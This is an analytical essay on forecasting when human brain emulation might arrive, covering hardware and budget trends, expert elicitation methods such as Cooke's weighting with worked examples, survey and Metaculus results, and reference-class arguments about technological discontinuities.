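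The gap between chip speed and memory is widening. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo and Fleming (2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's chips doubles every 1.4 to 1.7 years at 16-bit and 32-bit precision, while memory size and bandwidth take 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. If these trends continued for 20 years, even the slower speed trend would make chips 4,000 times faster, with only about 60 times the memory.

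### Budgets in 2026

The $1 billion ceiling on budgets looks low now. Individual AI data centers cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, expects the 14 largest publicly owned operators to put close to $750 billion into capital investments in 2026. They are spending it on AI, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. But a company that already owned the machines could lend them to an emulation project for a few weeks. Raising the ceiling from $1 billion to $100 billion, while keeping each tenfold range equally likely, would multiply the typical budget by ten and make enough computing affordable five or six years sooner.

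Even the largest sites are still too small for level 5. Epoch AI measures their computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. The largest site in May 2026 was equivalent to 760,000 H100s, about a thirteenth of what a level 5 emulation needs. The largest site's capacity has been doubling every seven months, and at that pace one site would be large enough in 2028. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the world's yearly supply of AI chips at roughly 10²² operations a second, enough for one such emulation.

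Electricity would be a large expense at this scale. Sandberg estimated how much power emulations would use and found that most would need far more than a brain, but he did not include the cost in the projects' expenses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computers in the Colossus 2 data center draw about 946 megawatts, and the group had projected 1.1 million H100 units there by July. At that ratio of power to H100 units, a level 5 emulation would draw almost nine gigawatts, which would cost $15 billion a year at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour.

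### Which way the results would move

Cheaper chips and larger budgets make computing ready sooner. In the run worked by hand, a $100 million project could afford its level 5 emulation in 2043 instead of 2049 at the current trend. Emulation would still arrive in 2062, because modelling was last, but $1 million would then buy about 20 emulations instead of four. In the level 6 variation, computing would be ready in 2060 instead of 2064, so modelling would come last and emulation would arrive two years earlier. Computing would come last in fewer than 56% of all runs, and more arrivals would come with a hardware overhang.

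The shared start date makes the forecast later instead. Twelve of the 30 years in its range have passed, and the largest current mammal brain-mapping projects aim to cover ten cubic millimetres, 2% to 3% of a mouse brain. If that does not count as the industrial effort Sandberg had in mind, the start must fall between 2026 and 2044. The average start date then moves from 2029 to 2035, and scanning and modelling are delayed by the same six years.

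Sandberg also put no limit on the cost of the scan, and suggested adding one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is some 2,400 times larger, so imaging one in ten years would take about 19,000 microscopes. At $500,000 to $10 million each, the microscopes alone would cost $10 billion to $190 billion. Swelling the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can be used may greatly reduce that cost. Until it does, a project with Sandberg's largest budget could pay for neither the scan nor a level 5 computer, and if the simulation included both costs, scanning would arrive last in more than 8% of runs.

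## How are experts asked, and what do they say?

Sandberg's simulation mostly combines one person's guesses. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting probabilities from several people who know a subject and combining them. The best-known opinions about emulation come from surveys and polls that skip some of its steps.

### The steps of an elicitation

An organiser who asks experts how many years will pass between the first emulation of a mouse and the first emulation of a person must define both events so exactly that two people reading the news in 2070 would agree whether each had happened. A "mouse emulation" could mean a model that sleeps, wakes and feeds like any mouse, or one that remembers a maze that a particular mouse had learned, and the two could arrive decades apart.

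The organiser then chooses experts with different backgrounds and asks what each stands to gain from the answer. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compared five procedures used in healthcare and concluded that very little is known about what makes a good expert, beyond having few conflicts of interest. Before giving their estimates, the experts receive a summary of the evidence and practise on other questions, because knowledge of neuroscience does not teach people how to state probabilities.

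Next, each expert privately gives a low value, a high value and then a middle one, which might be 5, 60 and 20 years. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If the low and high values stand for the 5% and 95% points, the organiser can point out that the answer implies one chance in twenty that the gap is longer than 60 years, and the expert may decide that this is too confident. The experts then compare reasons and revise their answers, and the organiser combines them.

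Soares and colleagues warn that expert elicitation may not be worth the effort when experts know too little to narrow the range, as with infection rates for a new virus. The time between a mouse emulation and a human one could be such a case. Experts might give a range of 2 to 150 years, which would at least discourage anyone from planning around a single number.

### Three methods and one group

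The European Food Safety Authority has three standard methods for asking experts, Delphi, Sheffield and Cooke, according to *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024). An invented example shows how the methods differ. Three experts estimate the chance that a human emulation will follow the first mouse emulation within ten years. Carla says 10%, David 30% and Emma 90%, an average of 43%.

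With the Delphi method, the three never talk to one another. The organiser sends round an anonymous summary of the answers and asks again, sometimes several times. If Carla moves to 15% and Emma to 60% while David stays at 30%, the new average is 35%. This stops anyone from dominating the group, but it also means they can't question a strange answer. Some organisers stop when enough people agree, and Soares and colleagues found that this threshold has ranged from 51% to 80%. The Food Safety Authority's version doesn't need a threshold because it fixes the number of rounds and then averages the answers.

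The Sheffield method starts with private answers too, but then a trained facilitator leads a discussion. It might reveal that Emma assumed AI would run the laboratories by then, while Carla assumed it would not. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing all three, and the group settles on 25%. Emma can accept that figure without giving up her own view. However, a group that has worked hard to agree may report less uncertainty than its members feel.

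Cooke's method keeps the three answers unchanged and weights each expert by how well they do on test questions whose answers the organiser already knows.

### Cooke's weights, worked through

For each test question, an expert gives a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the true answers to ten questions will fall into these intervals, from lowest to highest, 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 times on average.

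The score compares the actual counts, n, with the expected counts, e:

T = 2 × Σ n ln(n/e)

Carla's counts are 1, 4, 5 and 0, so T = 2 × [ln(1/0.5) + 4 ln(4/4.5) + 5 ln(5/4.5)] = 1.5. The empty interval adds nothing to the sum. For a perfectly calibrated expert, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, so it would be at least 1.5 in 68% of cases. Carla's calibration score is therefore 0.68.

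Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrow ranges. Suppose each expert's range from low to high value always covers the same share, w, of the plausible answers and is centered within them. The information score is then 0.9 ln(0.9/w) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − w)). In the table, w is 30% for Carla, 20% for David and 10% for Emma.

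| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 60% |
| David | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 40% |
| Emma | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.4% |

The combined forecast is 18%, less than half of the simple average. Emma's 90% gets little weight because six of the ten true answers fell outside her ranges, which should have contained nine. She could still be right about emulation. The full method would probably exclude her, since it sets a minimum calibration score. That minimum is chosen to make the combined forecast do as well as possible on the test questions.

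With so few questions, a single answer can change the weights a lot. If one of the two answers that fell below David's low value had been slightly above it, his calibration score would have been 0.83 instead of 0.31. His weight would have risen from 40% to 64%, and the combined forecast from 18% to 23%.

The same problem arose in practice when Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten test questions. Cooke's method gave them weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48. Four of the questions asked for a number of patients per 100,000 instead of a percentage, and on those the first expert's answers were far from the others'. Without those four questions, the first expert would have had the largest weight, 0.45. The three experts' views moved closer together when they discussed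 the questions in a Sheffield session, which suggests that the first expert may have misjudged the scale. Discussion can correct this kind of mistake, which Cooke's method treats as a lack of knowledge.

The Sheffield method gave the most accurate answers on two of three measures, and Cooke's method did on the third. But the Sheffield method had an advantage, because the experts were answering the same questions for the second time. All three ways of combining answers, including a plain average, beat every individual expert on two of the measures.

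### Do the test questions test the right thing?

Giving every expert equal weight makes sense if their scores differ only by luck. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) calls this assumption the Random Expert Hypothesis. Some evidence counts against it. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens in which teachers at a technical training institution clearly outscored its students on technical questions. The same paper criticizes another test by Cooke and Goossens, which compared Cooke's weights with simple averaging, because it judged both methods by Cooke's own score on the same questions that had set the weights.

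Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, used simulated experts to test the weights on new questions. Without a minimum calibration score, the weights cut the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. The usual minimum, which leaves one or two experts with nearly all the weight, produced little or no gain.

Calleo also found that related test questions exaggerate experts' failings. If one surprise affects many answers, an expert who didn't foresee it gets them all wrong. In three studies on political violence, conflict and oil markets, 18 to 21 questions gave as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

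An organiser testing emulation experts might ask how many cubic millimetres of mouse brain researchers will have mapped by the end of next year, what the mapping will cost and how many hours of proofreading it will take. One better tracing program would change all three answers, so the questions would not be independent tests. Researchers who used Cooke's method to forecast antibiotic resistance could test their experts on resistance rates from earlier years, but there are no earlier emulations to ask about. Predicting next year's brain maps well would not show that an expert can predict what will happen in 2070.

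Experts' results on test questions are still a good reason to be wary of the ranges they state. Calleo found that 75% of 453 experts, across 45 published studies, had calibration scores below 0.05. A well-calibrated expert should score that low only one time in twenty. Even if each study's questions carried only half as much information as they seemed to, more than half of the experts would still score below 0.05.

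### What neuroscientists say

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They wrote to people who had published on engrams (the physical traces of memories) and to people who had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

| | Engram researchers | COSYNE presenters |
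|---|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Responses | 33 (12.1%) | 279 (7.3%) |
| Finished the survey | 25 | 205 |
| Payment for finishing | $75 | $20 |

Low response rates matter most when people's opinions affect whether they answer. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply. About three quarters of those who started the survey finished it. The payment should also have attracted some people with no strong views. The researchers first offered a tenth of the COSYNE group no payment, and far fewer of them replied.

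Under the survey's strict definition, an emulation had to behave indistinguishably from the original. For one question, respondents considered a perfectly preserved animal brain, a detailed map of its structure, and recordings of brain activity from other animals of the same species. Their median probability that this material could in theory yield an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories was 40%. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of that animal's own brain cells.

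The respondents may be split into two groups that those medians don't show. On a related question, whether anyone could in theory decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few people may hold a view near the median. A Sheffield facilitator who brought such a group to agree on 40% would have removed evidence of this split, the most informative part of the result.

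The participants also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Participants had to choose from eleven listed years or "never", so the dates for humans are less precise than they look. The 90% date for humans is also hard to reconcile with the 62% chance that emulation is possible even in theory, unless many participants assumed it was possible when giving dates.

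Greater expertise made little difference to the answers. On the question about decoding memories, the engram researchers' median was 30% and the COSYNE group's was 50%, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.10). Only 25 engram researchers finished the survey, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Participants who rated themselves as knowing more about memory, preservation or neural modelling did not give clearly different answers to that question either. The strongest correlation the researchers found (0.76) was between participants' own estimates and their guesses about everyone else's. Neuroscientists on both sides of the question seem to think their colleagues agree with them.

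The experts surveyed agree more about where memories are stored than about how much detail a copy would need. About 70% thought that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. But only 46% agreed that anyone could in principle read a memory from a static map of the brain, even one that included every molecule, and 32% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 47% chose recordings of the brain's changing activity.

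### What forecasters say

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and have them scored for accuracy. Its users expect the first full emulation of a human brain much earlier than the neuroscientists do. In October 2025, the median date among 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. Metaculus users consider emulation as likely as not by then, while the median neuroscientist gives it a 10% chance by about the same date.

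A related question page, Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), shows the range around that date as January 2042 to 2207. This range, from the 25% point to the 75% point, covers half of the probability and spans 165 years. The neuroscientists' range for humans covers 80% of the probability but spans only 125 years.

Part of the difference comes from how the two groups' answers are summarised. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one distribution, which becomes wide if they disagree. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report the median of each answer, which leaves out most of the disagreement. If three people each gave a ten-year range, centred on 2050, 2100 and 2200, the median answers would make a ten-year range around 2100, while a combined distribution would span about 150 years. Individual Metaculus users are therefore not necessarily less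 certain.

### Who is an expert on emulation?

The people surveyed study memory and neural circuits, but a date for human emulation also depends on the price of chips in 2060, the cost of running thousands of microscopes, and whether anyone will pay for either. An economist or a chip designer would know more about some of these factors but less about neurons. People who build brain models know the obstacles best, but they have also staked their careers on overcoming them. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a survey of them would get about 36 replies at the COSYNE group's response rate.

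The 2007 Oxford workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap shows how much the choice of experts can matter. The organisers invited specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology, and deliberately left out social and economic consequences. They informally polled the group on levels of detail but did not ask when emulation would arrive. According to the Future of Humanity Institute report, the group thought scans would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. As a measure of opinion, the poll is now mainly of historical interest, but Sandberg's simulation followed it, so one workshop's views helped determine how much computing power his 100,000 runs required.

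A later workshop in Oxfordshire involved a different group. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists thirty participants from neuroscience, neurotechnology, AI and AI safety, who met partly to discuss how to speed up emulation. One speaker, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He thought researchers could scan every synapse in under a year for less than $100 million. The neuroscientists surveyed a year later gave a median date about a century after his. An elicitation could establish whether the two sides disagree about scanning, modelling or what counts as an upload, though no survey method can reconcile views that far apart.

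One way round the problem is to ask each group of experts only about its own subject. Suppose neuroscientists give modelling a 50% chance of being ready by 2070, microscope engineers give scanning 60% and chip designers give computing 90%. If the three are independent, the chance that all are ready is 27%. If success in one makes success in the others more likely, it could be as high as 50%. Somebody still has to judge how closely the three are linked, and no single group of specialists is qualified to do that.

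A forecast also need not give each group of experts equal weight. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short version of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, drew on more than a year of expert interviews and concluded that the main barrier to better models is a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. If that is right, people who record living brains should influence the forecast more than people who design chips.

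### Has anyone asked whether it will be sudden?

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked for dates, and did not ask whether emulation would work all at once or by degrees. Their medians seem to describe a slow transition, with 20 years between the worm and the mouse and another 60 before the first human. But the gap between two medians can differ greatly from the gap that most people expect. Consider three imaginary participants:

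| Participant | Mouse | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2040 | 2125 | 85 years |
| Second | 2065 | 2070 | 5 years |
| Third | 2150 | 2155 | 5 years |
| Median | 2065 | 2125 | 5 years |

The median dates match the real survey's and are 60 years apart, yet two of the three people expect a gap of only five years. Each real participant gave a date for both species, so the researchers could calculate each person's gap from the answers they already have. Those gaps would measure only the time between emulating the two species, so they would not show whether the last failed human emulation nearly worked or produced only noise.

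Two other Metaculus questions concern how quickly emulation would affect the world once it exists. In Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019), 41 forecasters estimated what an hour of emulated experience would cost at first. The median in October 2025 was $7,620, or about $15 million for a working year of 2,000 hours. But the middle half of the distribution ran from $138 to $381,000 an hour. At $138 an hour, an emulation would cost $276,000 a year, less than some surgeons earn. The forecasts therefore range from an emulation too expensive for use outside research to one that could immediately compete for highly paid work.

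The other question was about the largest number of people who will be uploaded in any five-year period, assuming emulation succeeds by 2100. The median answer was about 94,000, with a middle range from 649 to 17 million. Even a small number of uploads could have a large effect, since emulations can be copied.

The most direct question about speed was about "digital minds", meaning any computer systems that have subjective experience, rather than brain emulations alone. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked how long after the first digital mind the total capacity of all digital minds to be benefited or harmed would match that of various numbers of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a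 billion and ten for a trillion. Growing from the equivalent of a thousand humans to a million in one year would mean doubling about every five weeks.

This is a forecast of very sudden change, but not from emulation, because Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. One participant pointed out that this assumption favours fast growth, since digital minds that arrive so soon are probably easy to make. A few participants expected far slower growth, and the average time to match a billion humans was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never". Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

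The participants' reasons apply only partly to emulation. Several expected a hardware overhang. One participant assumed in a comment that each mind would need 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a trillion minds would need 10²⁷. A level 5 emulation needs 10²² operations a second, so a trillion would need 10³⁴, ten million times as much. In another comment, a participant suggested that machine-learning minds might multiply quickly while brain simulations faced more barriers.

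Participants whom Caviola and Saad asked about brain simulations thought them promising candidates for digital minds but slow to arrive. The median probability that a brain simulation could in principle have subjective experience was 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. But the median probability that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation was 15%, compared with 50% for a machine-learning system. Some participants cited the record of earlier projects, such as Europe's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and fell short of its most ambitious goals.

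## Which past events can serve as a guide?

Anyone who doubts brain simulation because the Human Brain Project fell short is forecasting from a single past case. Reference-class forecasting does this systematically, with many cases. Forecasters first look at how often similar projects had each outcome, and only then consider the details of the new project.

Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but actually finished one day before it. The students told researchers that they had finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past, so their record was a much better guide than their plans. Psychologists call a forecast based on past cases the outside view, and a forecast based on the details of the current case the inside view.

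### From a class to a forecast

The forecaster chooses a class of past cases, works out the base rate and adjusts it for whatever makes the new case different. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), on large infrastructure projects, recommends a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that its members resemble the new project. These aims conflict when similar projects are rare. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30 past projects.

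The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the basis of the method in 1979. As *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains, it pulls a forecaster's own guess towards the average of the class. A simple formula for this is:

forecast = class average + r × (own guess − class average)

Forecasters can start with the average time comparable projects took and move it toward a team's own estimate by a fraction r, which ranges from 0 if such estimates have been worthless in the past to 1 if they have been reliable. Suppose a team expects to map a mouse brain in five years, 25 comparable projects took 12 years on average, and r is 0.3. The forecast is then 12 + 0.3 × (5 − 12), or about ten years.

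*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes. The first human emulation might have such an outcome, though bridges rarely do.

### How often do technologies jump?

The broadest reference class for emulation is all past technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for discontinuities in 38 technological trends and measured their size in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year when it reached 600, then rose to 800 over the next five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The research group called a discontinuity "large" if it exceeded 100 years and "robust" if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

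*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 20 of the 38 trends it examined had a discontinuity of at least ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor. Some famous inventions are not on the list, including penicillin, which caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and chess programs, which improved smoothly.

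Some of these results depend on which curve the researchers extended. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that allows for this, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

The same data also give several base rates for large, robust discontinuities:

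| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |
| New data points that were one | 1.4% |
| Share of all progress that came from them | 14% |

The 32% is the share of trends that jumped at any time in the period studied, which for some trends was thousands of years. The 14% is closest to what a forecaster of emulation needs, which is the chance that one particular stretch of progress, from useless to working, will happen in a single step.

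All four rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts mostly studied trends that people had suggested as likely to contain discontinuities. It calls its result a loose upper bound. As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 of 1,000 trends contain a large discontinuity, and people suggest 30% of those trends but only 2.7% of the others. The researchers would then receive 12 trends with a discontinuity and 26 without. They would find a rate of 32%, as AI Impacts did, although the true rate is 4%.

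*A prior for technological discontinuities* reduces this problem by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities. Its author read about each one and judged that 12 had a big discontinuity, then guessed that about four of those, or 8% of the list, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. A comment on the essay allows a rough check. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies the author considered plausible cases of a big discontinuity, and had found large, robust ones in three. If the same proportion held for all 12, about five of the 50, or 10%, would qualify.

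Searching longer can also increase the number of discontinuities found. AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years and thought they were rare. After a longer search, Grace thought they were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

A forecaster who adjusts these rates for emulation has to decide what to measure. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Grace also found fewer discontinuities in measures of a technology's main purpose than in measures of secondary features. That suggests using a lower rate if the forecaster measures how much useful work an emulation does for its cost.

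Emulation's own usefulness is an awkward measure of discontinuity, because a technology that has been useless for 30 years has a past rate of progress of zero. Dividing even a small improvement by that rate gives an infinite discontinuity. A broader measure, such as the cost of an hour of skilled thinking, avoids this problem. But if the first emulation cost $20,000 an hour to run, it would not change that trend, since people already do the work for less.

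### Bombs, aeroplanes and ciphers

How sudden the arrival of nuclear weapons looks depends on what is measured. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about 11 more doublings, or 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress, but finds no clear progress in explosive power per dollar.

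AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the difference may arise because people search hard for small improvements in whatever they care about most, so those measures tend to rise smoothly. Money may also have contributed to the jump in power. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. But AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the government may have spent so much because physicists could already see that a jump was possible. Emulation could attract money in the same way if a mouse emulation convinced investors that a human one would work.

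Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people who compare AI to nuclear energy often aren't thinking of the jump in explosive power per kilogram, but of how a pile of uranium goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as its builders add material. If each fission causes k more on average, and k is below 1, a single fission sets off a chain that averages 1/(1 − k) fissions, counting itself, which is ten if k is 0.9 and a hundred if k is 0.99. Once k passes 1, the chain can grow until something stops it. This resembles the proposed threshold in emulation. The jump in explosive power per kilogram is evidence about trends across a whole industry, and doesn't show whether brains have such a threshold.

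The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a closer match for a hardware overhang. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but could not fly far enough to compete with them. Speed and range both improved, and by the time an aeroplane could cross the ocean, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. In emulation, cheaper computing would correspond to speed and better modelling to range.

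Such jumps can be predictable. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest aeroplane in AI Impacts' data for the route flew at 288 knots. Grace notes that anyone comparing the trends for rockets and planes could have predicted that the first missile to cross the ocean would break the speed record by a wide margin.

Ciphers offer an example of a hidden solution that works as soon as someone finds it. In Katja Grace's 2014 reading group, Paul Crowley described Nimbus, a cipher whose designer believed that breaking it would require trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. At a billion keys a second, that would take about 10²² years. Within a year of the cipher's publication, analysts found a weakness that had been there from the start. Their attack needed 256 chosen messages and about 2¹⁰ steps, which a computer can complete in well under a second.

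A missing fact about neurons could work the same way in emulation. But Crowley added that such collapses are rare for old ciphers, and people have studied neurons for more than a century. Cryptographers also design ciphers so that a nearly correct key reveals nothing, whereas evolution had no reason to make brains hard to copy.

### Measurement projects

Sandberg used the Human Genome Project as a guide to how long scanning would take. The project ran from 1990 to 2003. A commenter in Grace's reading group said its researchers spent most of that time improving their technology, then sequenced the largest share of the genome in the final year.

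Steady improvement is enough to produce this pattern. If a project doubles its output every year for 13 years, it has done only 1.6% of the work after seven years, and it does half of the work in the last year. Newspapers might call the project a failure halfway through those years, even though an engineer who knew the doubling time could predict when it would finish.

The history of genome sequencing suggests that brain scanning will speed up smoothly and that partial scans will be useful. Biologists studying one gene could use its sequence before the whole genome was finished, and neuroscientists can likewise use a map of one brain circuit. But this history offers little guidance on modelling. The full genome did not enable biologists to simulate a human cell, and researchers have not yet emulated the worm C. elegans, even though they have its connectome.

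### Humans, farming and industry

Hanson's reference class is the set of times when human economic growth suddenly sped up. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimated that the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population every 900 years, and the industrial economy every 15 years. Each change took less time than the old economy took to double. *Brain emulation economies* (2015) applies this pattern to emulation and forecasts the next sudden change within about a century.

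By this pattern, the next change would take less than 15 years, the current economy's doubling time. The two most recent transitions give very different estimates within that limit. If industry took 300 years to take over, that was a third of the farming economy's doubling time, and a third of 15 years is five years. If farming took 3,000 years, that was 1.2% of the hunters' doubling time, so the next change would take about nine weeks.

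Hanson argued that only something affecting nearly the whole economy could cause another change as large as the shifts to farming and industry. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that replaced human workers would qualify. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson found that the transition to farming was sharp because farming mostly replaced hunting, while the transition to industry was smoother because industry and farming helped each other. Emulations would compete with workers for the same jobs, so the shift to farming may be the better guide.

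The dates and speeds in that paper are unreliable. Hanson fitted two mathematical models to the same history, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. If the next speed-up resembles a past one, the economy's doubling time would then be between two and a half weeks and four years under the first model, and between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks under the second. The second model, which Hanson preferred, also put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, and both years had passed by the time he revised the paper in 2000. In a later version, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within the next century.

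The underlying data are also poor. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled such data, doubted that sophisticated mathematics reveals more about them than informal argument.

### A class with nothing in it

The class that best fits the argument for a threshold is copying a working system without understanding it. When Grace compared emulation to picking a lock, she could not name anything else that people try to copy this way. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for estimating a chance from few cases, shows what an empty class is worth:

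chance = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before any evidence, every underlying rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With no past cases to count, this assumption alone makes the probability of a sudden arrival 50%. If a forecaster instead starts with three equally likely outcomes (sudden, gradual and something in between), the corresponding rule makes it 33%, even though the evidence is the same.

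The table applies the rule to four classes. The last column shows the range that has a 90% chance of containing the true rate, under the same starting assumption.

| Class | Sudden cases | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' trends | 12 of 38 | 33% | 21–45% |
| Technologies on the Wikipedia list | About 4 of 50 | 10% | 4–17% |
| Copying without understanding | 0 of 0 | 50% | 5–95% |
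| Hanson's transitions | 3 of 3 | 80% | 47–99% |

The 80% is misleading because Hanson chose those three events for being sudden. A fairer class would include every innovation that might have sped up growth. Hanson has said that many dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone, while only three such transitions occurred. If there were 60 factors, the rule would give 4/62, or about 6%.

A forecaster could try to fill the empty class with Dolly the sheep, born in 1996. Her makers copied an adult animal without knowing in detail how a cell builds one, and she was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts. With so few cases, the estimate depends mostly on how the forecaster classifies her. Counting her as a sudden success raises it from 50% to 67%. But biologists had cloned frogs decades earlier, and sheep from embryo cells in the 1980s, so she could also count as a gradual success,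 which would lower the estimate to 33%.

### "Reference class tennis"

Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with another comparison. He was criticizing Hanson's use of farming and industry to predict the effects of advanced AI. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to argue this way, he would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. Whatever happened, someone could claim afterwards that their comparison had been right, since an abrupt takeover by one AI would resemble the origin of life, faster growth everywhere would resemble farming, and no change at all would resemble a failed prophecy.

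*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* parodies exchanges of analogies. In the parody, one side argues that AI will be slow because a computer has a hard case like a turtle, and turtles are slow. The other side argues that AI will be fast because it is dangerous like a tiger, and tigers are fast.

In a 2005 email, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky described the outside view as looking up what happened the last dozen times someone tried almost the same thing. He accepts it for students' essays, where the case being predicted resembles past cases as closely as they resemble one another. For new events he prefers to reason about causes, even if the predictions are vague. He particularly objected to treating a reference class as a reason to stop listening to other arguments.

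Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that inside and outside views differ only by degree. His fuller answer, from February 2013, appears in the collected Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. He denied that past transitions follow a hidden law or that his comparison was the only correct one. He wrote that the transitions supply a "useful, if weak" starting estimate. In his view, they suggest that such events are very rare, that each has spread its gains more equally than the last, and that better ways of sharing innovations seem to have been the main cause. He also wanted forecasters to prefer categories that many researchers have already tested on related problems, such as those of growth economics, to categories invented for the argument.

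Hanson's rule is a reasonable way to choose between classes for the economic effects of emulation, which growth economists study. But they have never tested their categories on whether a brain model with a few wrong receptors can think, so the rule gives little help with the threshold. Yudkowsky's preference for causes avoids the doubtful choice of class but requires a theory of how brains fail, which is also doubtful. The calculations with 10,000 parts showed how much such a theory depends on its assumptions.

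### Choosing a better class

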